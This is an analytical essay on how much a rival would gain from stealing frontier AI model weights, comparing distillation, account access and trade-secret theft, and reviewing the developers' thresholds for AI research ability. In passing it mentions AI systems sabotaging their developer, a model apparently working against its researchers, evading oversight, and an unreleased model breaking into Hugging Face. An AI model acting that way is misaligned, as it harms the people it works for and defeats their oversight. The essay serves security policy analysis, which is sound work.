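With a 12-month lag, the limit is 15 months for the modest speed-up and 36 months for the large one. If the thief could get an equivalent model within three months, perhaps from open weights or by distillation, the limits would fall to 3.75 and 9 months. Faster research can outweigh the head start only if s is above 2.

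The size of the lag is uncertain because outsiders see only the models that developers release. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a month after OpenAI's comparable o1, but Kokotajlo and colleagues think the true gap was wider, since OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months. Some models are never released. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, its strongest at the time, and did not plan to release it. A rival can't buy access to such a model or train on its answers in the ordinary way, so stealing its weights would bring the rival closer to the real frontier than any public product could.

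On the other hand, the formula generously assumes that the thief can build on the frontier model as soon as it has the weights. The weights don't include the data, code and experience that went into the model, which the thief may still need to make the next one. It can continue to train the stolen model, as DeepCent does in the scenario, but its own methods may remain a year out of date.

Suppose the thief needs d months to get the model working in its research, and only a fraction k of the head start is of any use to it. The gain becomes

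k × L + (s − 1) × (T − d).

If a thief who is 12 months behind gains only a quarter of that head start, and spends the first three months of a year preparing to use the model, the modest speed-up gives 3 + 2.25 = 5.25 months instead of 15. The large one gives 3 + 18 = 21 months instead of 36. A model that helps only modestly with research is therefore worth about two-thirds less to the thief, while one that triples the rate of progress remains very valuable.

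Almost any stolen frontier model would give a developer that is behind some initial help, but only a model that greatly speeds up research would keep adding to that gain as the developer used it to build better models. This is the reason to treat skill at AI research separately from general ability.

Both versions hold s constant. It might rise if the thief used the model to build a better one, or fall if good ideas became harder to find.

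A thief that gains months of progress also doesn't necessarily get that many months ahead, because the original developer still has the model too. Suppose the developer progresses at three times the normal pace, while a thief with fewer chips catches up on the day of the theft and then progresses at twice the normal pace. A year later, the developer has made 36 normal months of progress and the thief 24. The developer is then 12 normal months ahead, which it covers in 4 calendar months. Without the theft, it would have been 36 normal months ahead, or 12 calendar months. So the American lead in Aschenbrenner's example might not vanish for good, but it could become much shorter.

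### Why faster progress by the thief could be dangerous

Anthropic's *Risk Report* describes three dangers of automated research. First, very rapid progress in some technologies could shift the balance of power within and between countries. For example, an authoritarian regime with a self-reinforcing lead in AI might gain large and unexpected advantages in war and surveillance. Second, AI systems with dangerous goals might do much of the research themselves and use what they invent, so that people lose control altogether. Third, if AI automated AI research, progress could become fast enough to create a very broad set of other risks.

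Anthropic is most concerned about lasting changes in the global balance of power. It thinks the stakes could be several times higher than in any of its other threat models, which include biological weapons. Its best guess is that automated research is the most likely of these threats to transform the world.

All of these dangers could arise from the developer's own use of its models, without any theft. Theft would add another organisation that could cause them, and it might take less care. Anthropic warns that attackers who stole or tampered with its models might misuse them deliberately, give them malign goals or handle them in ways that undermine other safety measures.

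A theft could also make the original developer less careful. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one or two years leaves a reasonable margin for making superintelligent AI safe, while a lead of one or two months leaves none. In October 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, some OpenBrain researchers suspect that the latest model is working against them and want to stop using it. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. By then the theft has also led to American cyberattacks on DeepCent and military moves around Taiwan.

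Governments might also have less time to react. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that dangerous abilities could improve so quickly that governments notice new threats, such as help with weapons, too late for some defences. These threats would be even harder to notice if a secret programme were improving a model it had stolen.

Faster progress by a thief might not always be a disaster. Anthropic expects rapid automated research to bring enormous benefits too, and a second organisation could produce some of them. A single company with sole control of such a model might be a greater worry. In *AI 2027*, American officials fear that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, and a rival with a similar model could limit that power. But theft would be a poor way to limit it, because the model would go to whoever was best at stealing, without any agreement on how to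 use it, and both sides would be encouraged to hurry.

It is also very unclear how likely these outcomes are, and Anthropic says its staff have no consensus on the question. Anthropic calls the outcomes at least plausible once AI can automate nearly everything people do to advance research in key fields, including AI. The case for a global danger is much weaker for a model that makes research 25% faster, though a competitor might pay a great deal for it.

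### What each kind of thief would gain

A large commercial rival could start using a stolen model quickly, since it already has data centres, researchers and workflows, but for the same reason it has less to gain. If it is three months behind and the stolen model would make its progress only 10% faster than its own models do, it can gain at most 1.1 × 3 = 3.3 months. It would also have to hide the theft from customers, courts and most of its own staff. The gain could be much larger if one company pulled ahead. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine OpenBrain's competitors 3 to 9 months behind, and a competitor 9 months behind could gain up to 27 months from a model that tripled its rate of progress. The danger to everyone else would come mainly from a closer race between developers.

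The argument best fits theft by a state laboratory. Such a laboratory may be further behind, it can use spies to get the recipe as well as the weights, and foreign courts can do little to it. It might not need to hide the model, either. In a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, DeepCent is more than six months behind when China steals Agent-2. The company redirects its resources to fine-tuning the model, aiming to release it as Deep-1.

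Stolen weights would speed up AI research only for states with a serious AI programme. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but the secrets aren't very useful to Russia because it has no notable AI project of its own. Stolen weights would be more useful, since Russia could run the model for cyberattacks or other work, but it would get little AI research out of them without many more chips.

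A small group that wanted weapons would be in a worse position. It might have enough chips to run a few hundred agents, but hardly any left for experiments. It would do better to ask the stolen model about the weapon directly than to spend years trying to build a stronger model. Google DeepMind's original concern about malicious actors developing their own AI therefore seems more relevant to well-funded groups.

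That could change as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years. A model that sped up algorithmic progress would shorten the wait, provided the group could make the improvements itself or learn of them from others.

A group seeking political power might already be inside a government or an AI company, which could give it access to large data centres. Anthropic's concern about power within countries would apply directly to such a group. If the group worked for the developer, it could use the developer's workflows as well as the weights, so Google DeepMind's objection would not apply.

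## Other ways a programme could get the same research ability

A stolen model is worth less to a programme that could soon get similar help by other means. The programme might wait for someone to publish the weights of an equally good model, or train its own model on the answers of a better one. It might use the better model through a paid or fraudulent account, steal the methods behind it, or hire people who know them. The thief gains only what the stolen weights add to the best combination of these options.

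### Waiting for open weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run and retrain it as freely as stolen weights, but these models are weaker than those at the frontier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by four months on average since January. Its estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

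For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch's researchers took the open model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and looked for the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The time since that date was the day's lag. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of these recalculations. This test is lenient, and when they required the open model's central score to be higher than the older model's, the average lag grew to six months.

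Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, with a range of 148 to 159. That central score was still below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old.

The gap may be longer than four months even on the lenient test. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference might arise because the outside companies that host open models for private tests run them badly. But yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a different index and got a similar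 answer to Epoch's. On that index, the open model GLM-5.2 matched in June a closed model from 3.4 months earlier.

None of these figures is specific to AI research, and the lag varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at 6–7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and at about 7 months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Research agents, like hacking agents, must carry out long series of steps with tools, so six or seven months may be a better guess for AI research than four.

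The average gap in Epoch's scores was 8 points. Cunningham and colleagues matched a fourfold rise in staff productivity to a 16-point rise on the same index. At that rate, 8 points correspond to a factor of 4^(8/16) = 2, so a team with the best closed model would get roughly twice as much done as a team with the best open one. The true ratio is probably lower, because the fourfold figure is likely to be an overestimate.

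A short lag before an equivalent open model arrives limits how long a stolen model stays useful. By the months-gained formula, with a four-month lag, faster research can add at most 1 month to the thief's head start if the model speeds up progress by a quarter, and at most 8 months if it triples the pace. With a seven-month lag, the limits are 1.75 and 14 months. If the lag were four months, a thief who spent three months getting the model to work would have only one month to use it before the open model arrived.

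A delay of a few months could still matter a lot if AI were speeding up research. A developer working at three times the normal pace makes a year's normal progress in four months, so a rival that waited four months for open weights would be a year of normal progress behind. The rival would also depend on somebody choosing to publish the weights. Alibaba has released the weights of many of its Qwen models, but Epoch lists Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's servers. A company whose model could do most of its research would have even more reason to keep the weights private.

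### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many requests and trains another model to give similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. It becomes a problem when a company does it to a rival's model without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger numbers. It accuses seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them.

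| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What it copied, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering and long agent tasks, for its Qwen models |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | Reasoning, for its Kimi models |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, for its GLM models |
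| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Answers to its own users' conversations and coding sessions |

The other two companies were SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller of American models, apparently to collect the exchanges of the reseller's users.

Most of these companies wanted the reasoning that Claude writes out before it answers. This reasoning is better training material than the answer alone, because the student model can learn the steps as well as the result. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training.

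The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations the same week in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies and said these had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They consider distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say it has greatly shortened development times and cut costs.

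The accusers have a stake in the matter, since Anthropic competes with the companies it names and the agencies want to protect the American lead in AI. Anthropic's counts come from its own records, and outsiders can't check how it traced accounts to particular companies. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The practice isn't limited to Chinese companies. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American*, OpenAI has pointed out that Elon Musk admitted in court to using its models' output to train models at his company xAI.

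Even if the counts are right, they measure how much data the companies collected, not how much their models improved. Anthropic says that fewer exchanges were enough for significant gains in coding, reasoning and agent tasks in its own experiments. It also says Alibaba distilled Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 into three generations of Qwen. One of those models, Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, scored about 150 on Epoch's index in April, compared with 155 for Opus 4.6, which was two months older. This gap suggests that the copying was far from complete, although most of the Alibaba exchanges that Anthropic counted took place after that Qwen model came out.

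A company that distils a rival's model owns the weights of the result and can use it privately for research. But it needs a good model of its own to start from and enough chips to train it. Distillation is probably also part of the reason open-weight models are only a few months behind, since several of the accused companies publish their weights. If American developers stopped distillation, the lag might grow.

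### Using the model through an account

A programme can also get help with AI research by asking the model for it, without stealing its weights. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its internal infrastructure for building models, create practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and study new model architectures. It also reports that Zhipu used Claude to grade its models' answers and filter training data, and that SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs.

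For a programme with few chips, using the model through an account has one clear advantage over stealing it. The model runs on the developer's hardware, so the programme can keep all its own chips for experiments instead of setting some aside to run a stolen copy.

Companies in most countries can pay for access to the models. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, Russia or Iran, so Chinese companies went through resellers that spread requests over thousands of accounts, many opened with false identities or stolen cards. Bans have had limited effect. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Anthropic now requires proof of identity for accounts that look suspicious.

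The user's main problem is that the developer can read the requests. Anthropic could describe Alibaba's research projects because Alibaba had sent the work to Claude. DeepSeek also passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, apparently without telling the customers, and in one case this exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. A secret state programme would have good reason not to send its training code to an American company.

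The developer can also secretly make the help worse. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the American agencies suggest giving suspected distillers altered answers or switching them to a weaker model without notice. A research team treated this way might spend weeks running experiments with subtly bad code.

Account holders can't freely retrain the model, and they can only use models that the developer sells. Distillation is also limited to those models. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which are not open to the general public.

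### Stealing methods or hiring the people who know them

Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods, code and settings that reduce the computing power needed to train or run a model. Whoever steals them still has to train a model, so they are most useful to a programme that already has a lot of computing power.

Stolen methods can stay useful for longer than stolen weights. Suppose a programme's methods are a year behind the leader's, and algorithms improve threefold a year. With the leader's methods, the programme could train a given model with a third of the computing power. It would make the same saving on later models, until it would have found or read about the methods anyway. Stolen weights lose most of their value once the programme can get a better model, which may take only a few months according to Epoch's figures.

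Methods are also much easier to steal than weights. One terabyte of weights is 100 million times larger than the ten kilobytes that Dean allows for a month's most important secrets. Limits on outgoing data that would slow down a theft of weights would therefore not stop someone from sending out a page of notes.

Hiring is an alternative to spying, because employees know many of the methods. A company can openly recruit a rival's researchers, who bring skills and a sense of which ideas have failed, although they are not legally allowed to bring trade secrets. But each person usually knows only part of the system, and a state laboratory in a rival country may struggle to attract these researchers.

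Whether a programme would gain more by stealing a leading company's weights or its methods depends on how good the model is at research. Today's models still need a great deal of direction, so a well-equipped programme might gain more from the methods. A model that could do research by itself might rediscover the methods, so its weights would be more useful to steal.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed a documented theft of AI secrets. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that, according to prosecutors, he copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training models, but they did not include a finished model.

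Hiring also played a part. Soon after Ding began copying files, a young Chinese company called Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, while still working at Google. In a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it." This was a sales pitch, and it doesn't show that Zhisuan ever built such a platform. Some of the chip designs would have been little use to a company that couldn't get similar chips made.

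In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison for the thefts.

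Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has appealed to have the espionage convictions reinstated, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding has appealed his own conviction. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry objected and denied that the country's AI achievements had anything to do with stolen secrets.

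Ding was a careless thief. He promoted Google's technology to investors in China and had an intern use his badge so that he would seem to be in the office. Yet in December 2023, 19 months after his first upload, he still worked at Google and could download the stolen files to his own computer. A more discreet employee might never have been noticed.

### How the routes compare

The following table sets the four routes beside the theft of weights. The entries are rough judgements.

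| Route | Speed | Completeness | Compute needed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | About 4 to 7 months behind the best released models | Full control of a weaker model | Enough to run the model | Irrelevant, because downloading is legal |
| Distillation | Weeks or months to collect answers, then time to train | Part of the original's skill, in a model the programme owns | Enough to train and run a model | High for large campaigns, though often only after the company has the data |
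| Accounts | Immediate | All of a released model's skill, but little or no retraining | Almost none | Low for modest use, high for heavy or fraudulent use |
| Secrets or hiring | Months, because the programme must still train a model | Methods that help with later models, but no model | Enough to train a frontier model | Low for what people remember, higher for copied files |
| Stolen weights | Weeks or months to get the model working | Full control of the original, even if it is unreleased | Enough to run the model | Uncertain: large transfers are easier to notice, but a careful thief might hide one |

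If the developer already sells access to the model, a programme can use it through accounts, distil some of its skill, and expect an open-weight equivalent within months. Stealing the weights would mainly let the programme use the model privately, retrain it freely and avoid being cut off. These advantages could matter a lot to a secret state programme, but much less to a company that can buy access legally.

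If a developer keeps a model for its own research, a rival can't use it through an account or distil it. An open-weight equivalent might also take much longer than four months to appear, since the published estimates only compare models that outsiders can test. The rival would then have to steal the weights, or obtain the methods and train a similar model itself. A developer's strongest internal model may therefore need better protection than the models it sells, even if it is only slightly more capable.

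## The thresholds developers have set for AI research ability

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each use capability thresholds to decide when a model is good enough at AI research to need stronger protection. All three define AI research ability by what a model does for its own developer, such as replacing the company's researchers or speeding up its progress. None of the definitions includes how much the model would help another programme, so a model could be well worth stealing before it crosses most of these thresholds.

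### The definitions

The table shortens the wording of the thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (July 2026), version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework (April 2026) and version 2 of OpenAI's framework (April 2025).

| Threshold | Condition | Point of comparison | When a model can meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first test | The model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, at up to about five times their cost | Anthropic's own staff | Before any speed-up |
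| Anthropic, second test | AI progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further | The expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without much AI help | Before or after a speed-up |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | People have used the model to develop AI, and progress has become substantially faster | Historical rates | After a speed-up |
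| Google, automation level 1 | The model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Google's own teams | Before any speed-up |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as a very good research engineer assisting each researcher | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Before overall progress speeds up |
| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator | The model is a superhuman research scientist | Human scientists | Before any speed-up |
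| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator | A new generation of models takes a fifth of the usual time, for several months | Progress in 2024 | After a speed-up |

Anthropic's threshold covers research in any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now, Anthropic tests models only on AI research, which probably suits current models best and is easier to assess. A model crosses the threshold if it meets either of the two tests.

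The first test is whether models could fully replace Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of 5. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, an AI replacement could presumably cost up to $5 million and still meet the test. Replacing staff at that price would slow research down, because the same budget would buy only a fifth as much research. But if the cost of running a model of a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, the replacement would cost the same as the researcher after about a year and a half. The factor of 5 therefore gives some early warning. The test is strict about ability, however, since a model that could do only 95% of the work would not meet it.

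The second test is for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic has to observe or expect AI capabilities improving at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI help, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. In its example, this means an 81× effective scale-up in a year instead of the normal 9×. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or compute, accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must point to even greater acceleration. Anthropic doesn't name an index for measuring this, and it says it can't yet give much detail about which evaluations will determine whether the test is met.

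Google's two levels concern research in machine learning, the branch of AI behind current models. A model reaches acceleration level 1 once people have used it to develop AI, resulting in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates." Google DeepMind gives no figure for "substantially" and no dates for "historical". To reach automation level 1, a model must be able to do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, which presumably means every such team. Its costs must be "approximately comparable" to those of the researchers, so a model that cost three times as much would probably fall short of this level but could meet Anthropic's first test.

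OpenAI has two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI considers this met if the model is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it makes a generation's worth of improvement possible in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement like the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks. At Critical, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

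A fivefold speed-up is much harder to reach than Anthropic's doubling. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3× in a normal year, so 9× combined. Five years of progress in one year would therefore be a scale-up of 9⁵ = 59,049×. If compute still grew only 3×, algorithms would have to supply the other 19,683×, which is nine normal years of algorithmic improvement, compared with three for a doubling.

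### How the definitions changed

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without help) but no separate one for AI research. In October 2024, Anthropic turned the replication threshold into a checkpoint that only triggers more testing, and added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. Anthropic worried that AI might improve faster than the company could evaluate the risks. It also thought that skill at AI research might be an early sign that models would soon automate research in other fields.

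In March 2025 Anthropic split this threshold in two. The lower one, AI R&D-4, was for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The higher one was for models that could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. That May, Anthropic said the dangers it associated with AI R&D-4 "generally do not depend on model weight theft". It was worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside. Models at this level still required the stronger protection of the ASL-3 Security Standard. But Anthropic cited the limited role of weight theft in these dangers as one reason for narrowing the standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state.

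By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it harder to be confident that its models were below AI R&D-4, and was relying on more subjective judgements than it liked. Later that month it rewrote the whole policy. The new wording included AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year." Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic changed the text to make clear that it meant the rate of progress, which is usually harder to double.

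Anthropic revised the threshold again in July to address the case where AI only makes up for a slowdown. The threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but Anthropic acknowledged in that revision that it "has proven difficult to operationalize." The current policy has no equivalent of the entry-level threshold, although Anthropic says it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards.

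In May 2024, Google DeepMind's acceleration level was based on a forecast of what a model could do, and the example was a model that could triple the pace of algorithmic progress. After revisions in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, the level applies only once the acceleration has happened, and it no longer includes a figure. The latest version also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant but less than severe risks. The one listed beside the AI research levels concerns a model's ability to understand its situation and evade oversight, so there is still no lower level for research skill.

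OpenAI originally treated self-improvement as part of a broader category, Model Autonomy. In April 2025 it separated self-improvement from a model's ability to replicate itself or act alone for long periods, because it considered rapid, hard-to-track acceleration a distinct danger. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged that the High threshold for self-improvement was "not too high" and that models below it were not frightening in this respect.

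OpenAI may soon change that wording. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI no longer thought the framework fitted the systems it was building, since most of it dated from December 2023. The immediate reasons were that a model called Astra seemed close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still assessed Astra under the existing framework. No replacement seems to have appeared by the start of December, so the self-improvement thresholds of 2025 apparently still apply.

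### Waiting for acceleration to happen

A developer can, at least in principle, check a predictive threshold by finding out what a model can do, but it can check a retrospective threshold only after people have used the model for research and progress has sped up. OpenAI calls its predictive thresholds leading indicators and its retrospective thresholds lagging indicators.

Developers have good reason to wait for evidence of actual progress, which is harder to dispute than a test score. Staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, so a developer that relied on their impressions might impose costly security on a model that made little difference to its research.

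A thief could start using a model's weights before the developer has evidence that the model speeds up research. A model might be ready in January, spread through the company's research teams in February, and double the rate of progress from March. The developer would then need enough months of faster progress to rule out noise. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Anthropic's models improved by roughly one point a month between early 2025 and mid-2026. A doubled rate would add one extra point a month, or three points after three months, while Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 alone was 11 points wide. Using only this index, the developer could take most of a year to detect the doubling. Developers have more precise measures of their own, but even with those, someone who copied the weights in January would have been using them for months before the developer confirmed the doubling.

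Anthropic can avoid some of this delay because its second test lets it act when it expects a doubling. This helps only if the company has good grounds for a forecast and is willing to trust it.

OpenAI's lagging indicator would probably take the longest to trigger. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that about three years of effective progress would accumulate first. At five times the normal pace, three years of progress takes just over seven months, which is a generous reading of "several months". If the phrase means three months, 15 months of progress would accumulate, plus any made while the pace was rising towards fivefold. The essay also criticises OpenAI for not defining a generational improvement or explaining how to compare releases. The leading indicator might trigger earlier, but only if OpenAI recognised that it had a superhuman research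 scientist. According to the essay, self-improvement was also the only tracked category for which the report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 listed no external evaluators.

Google tries to give itself some time by setting alert thresholds slightly below each critical level, for models that might reach that level before the next full assessment. For the automation level, a developer could base an alert on tests of how much of a team's work a model can do. An early warning for the acceleration level is harder to devise, because a moderate rise in the pace of progress would appear only after the developer had started using the model.

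Google DeepMind commits to a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, and may run tests at other times. A model that Google kept for its own research might therefore go longer without a full assessment, although rivals couldn't access it through an account or distill it.

OpenAI's High threshold leaves more time than the others. OpenAI says that by the time a model reaches High, the company should already have made significant progress on the security and safety research needed for Critical. A model could reach High well before it visibly affected the overall pace of AI progress.

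### When AI only makes up for a slowdown

If progress would run at b times its old pace without AI, and AI multiplies the pace by m, the observed pace is

b × m.

Suppose good ideas become harder to find, so that progress without AI would fall to half its old pace (b = 0.5), while AI doubles that pace (m = 2). The observed pace is then 1, so someone looking only at the rate of progress would see no change.

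The possibility that a slowdown in progress could offset the help from AI led to Anthropic's July revision. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. The company reasons that if the slowdown keeps offsetting the help from AI, there may be a strong argument for expecting the trend to continue instead of accelerating. The threshold excludes this case because it requires progress at twice the fastest previous rate.

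Google's acceleration level would not apply either, since it compares progress with historical rates, and neither would OpenAI's lagging indicator. OpenAI's High threshold might apply, because it depends on how much help researchers get.

Anthropic's reasoning makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress. But a thief gains from m, whatever the value of b. A thief affected by the same slowdown would still progress twice as fast with the stolen model as without it. By the months-gained formula, a thief 12 months behind could gain up to 24 months of progress, measured at its slower normal pace, and half of that would come from faster research.

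The thief might also escape the slowdown, because a programme that is still catching up can use ideas that the leader has already found. Its b might therefore be close to 1, in which case the stolen model would double the thief's old rate of progress, even if it seemed to do nothing for the owner's. Staffing can have a similar effect. If AI only replaced a year's hiring, the owner's pace would stay the same, but a thief that could not have hired those people would gain extra labour.

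A slowdown can also end suddenly. If a shortage of compute caused it, a new data centre might bring b back to 1. The owner's pace would then double without any change to the model, and strict protection might start only after the weights had been in use for a year.

Conversely, progress might accelerate mainly for reasons other than AI. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes the company's 2026 acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to automation. Anthropic's second test excludes a doubling unrelated to automation, but it requires only that automation plausibly made a substantial contribution. Careful people could disagree about whether the same records meet that condition, since nobody can observe what the pace would have been without AI.

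### When people still direct the research

If a model made every researcher three times as productive but people still chose the projects and checked the results, neither Anthropic's first test nor Google's automation level would apply.

Whether the other thresholds would apply depends on how much the extra output speeds up progress. If the rate of algorithmic improvement rises with the square root of research effort (λ = 0.5), tripling the effort makes algorithms improve about 1.7 times as fast. If half of overall progress comes from algorithms and compute grows as usual, overall progress is then about 1.4 times as fast. That is well short of the doubling in Anthropic's threshold and the fivefold pace in OpenAI's. It is unclear whether Google would count it as a substantial acceleration.

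The model would probably reach OpenAI's High threshold, because giving each researcher one good assistant roughly doubles the workforce, and the model triples output. The comparison is inexact, since an AI that never sleeps and knows every programming language may be worth more than a human assistant in some jobs and less in others. Using a fixed 2024 baseline is useful because it keeps the standard for later models from rising as researchers get used to AI help.

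The other thresholds miss little in this case. If stealing the weights gave a thief all of this speed-up, a year of use would add about 4.4 months to the thief's head start, or 2.2 months if it gave them half. That might be quite valuable to a competitor, but it hardly justifies extreme security.

The case is more serious if the developer keeps people in charge of research that the model could do alone. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) lists building an automated AI researcher and finding ways for people to stay in the self-improvement loop among the company's goals. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. Requiring human approval might keep OpenAI's progress well below the fivefold mark, but a thief with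 the same weights could remove that requirement and go faster. A predictive threshold would still cover such a model if the developer tested what it could do without people, and not only how the company used it.

### When a weaker programme gains more than the owner

A developer that measures its own speed-up perfectly may still underestimate how much a thief would gain. For example, a model might be able to do the work of competent research engineers but have no exceptional insight. Its owner employs 1,000 researchers and can run enough copies to add the equivalent of 1,000 more. If a state laboratory with 50 researchers and half the owner's chips stole the model, it could add the equivalent of 500 more.

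| | Owner | Thief |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers before | 1,000 | 50 |
| Researchers plus AI equivalents | 2,000 | 550 |
| Growth in research effort | 2× | 11× |
| Speed-up in algorithmic progress (λ = 0.5) | 1.4× | 3.3× |
| Speed-up in overall progress | 1.2× | 2.2× |

The last row again assumes that half of normal progress comes from algorithms. The owner's progress is only 20% faster, far short of meeting Anthropic's second threshold test, while the thief's has more than doubled. The thief may still be slower than the owner in absolute terms, because the thief began with far fewer researchers.

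These figures rest on assumptions that favour the thief: that 50 people can direct the work of ten times as many agents, that stealing the weights transfers the whole benefit, that the thief has enough compute for the extra experiments, and that it does not already have good coding models. Even so, an organisation that is short of researchers can gain more from such agents than one that already employs many of the best researchers.

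How much a model speeds up research also depends on the kind of work. A model might know enough about established methods to help a less experienced team repeat what the leaders did a year ago, yet be little use for finding new methods. It would barely speed up its owner's research but might save the less experienced team months.

Google DeepMind assumes that no other group will put significantly more effort into AI research. That is a reason to think others won't get more research out of the model than Google can. But the model could still make at least as much difference to them, because they start with less.

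The thresholds can also overstate the value of stealing a model. A model might meet a threshold when an open-weight model of similar ability is available to everyone, so stealing it would add little. Google DeepMind partly allows for this, as it may lower its recommended level of security if publicly available models have similar abilities and weaker protection. But it does not provide for raising that level when a model would be unusually useful to a programme with few researchers.

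### Measures closer to what a thief would gain

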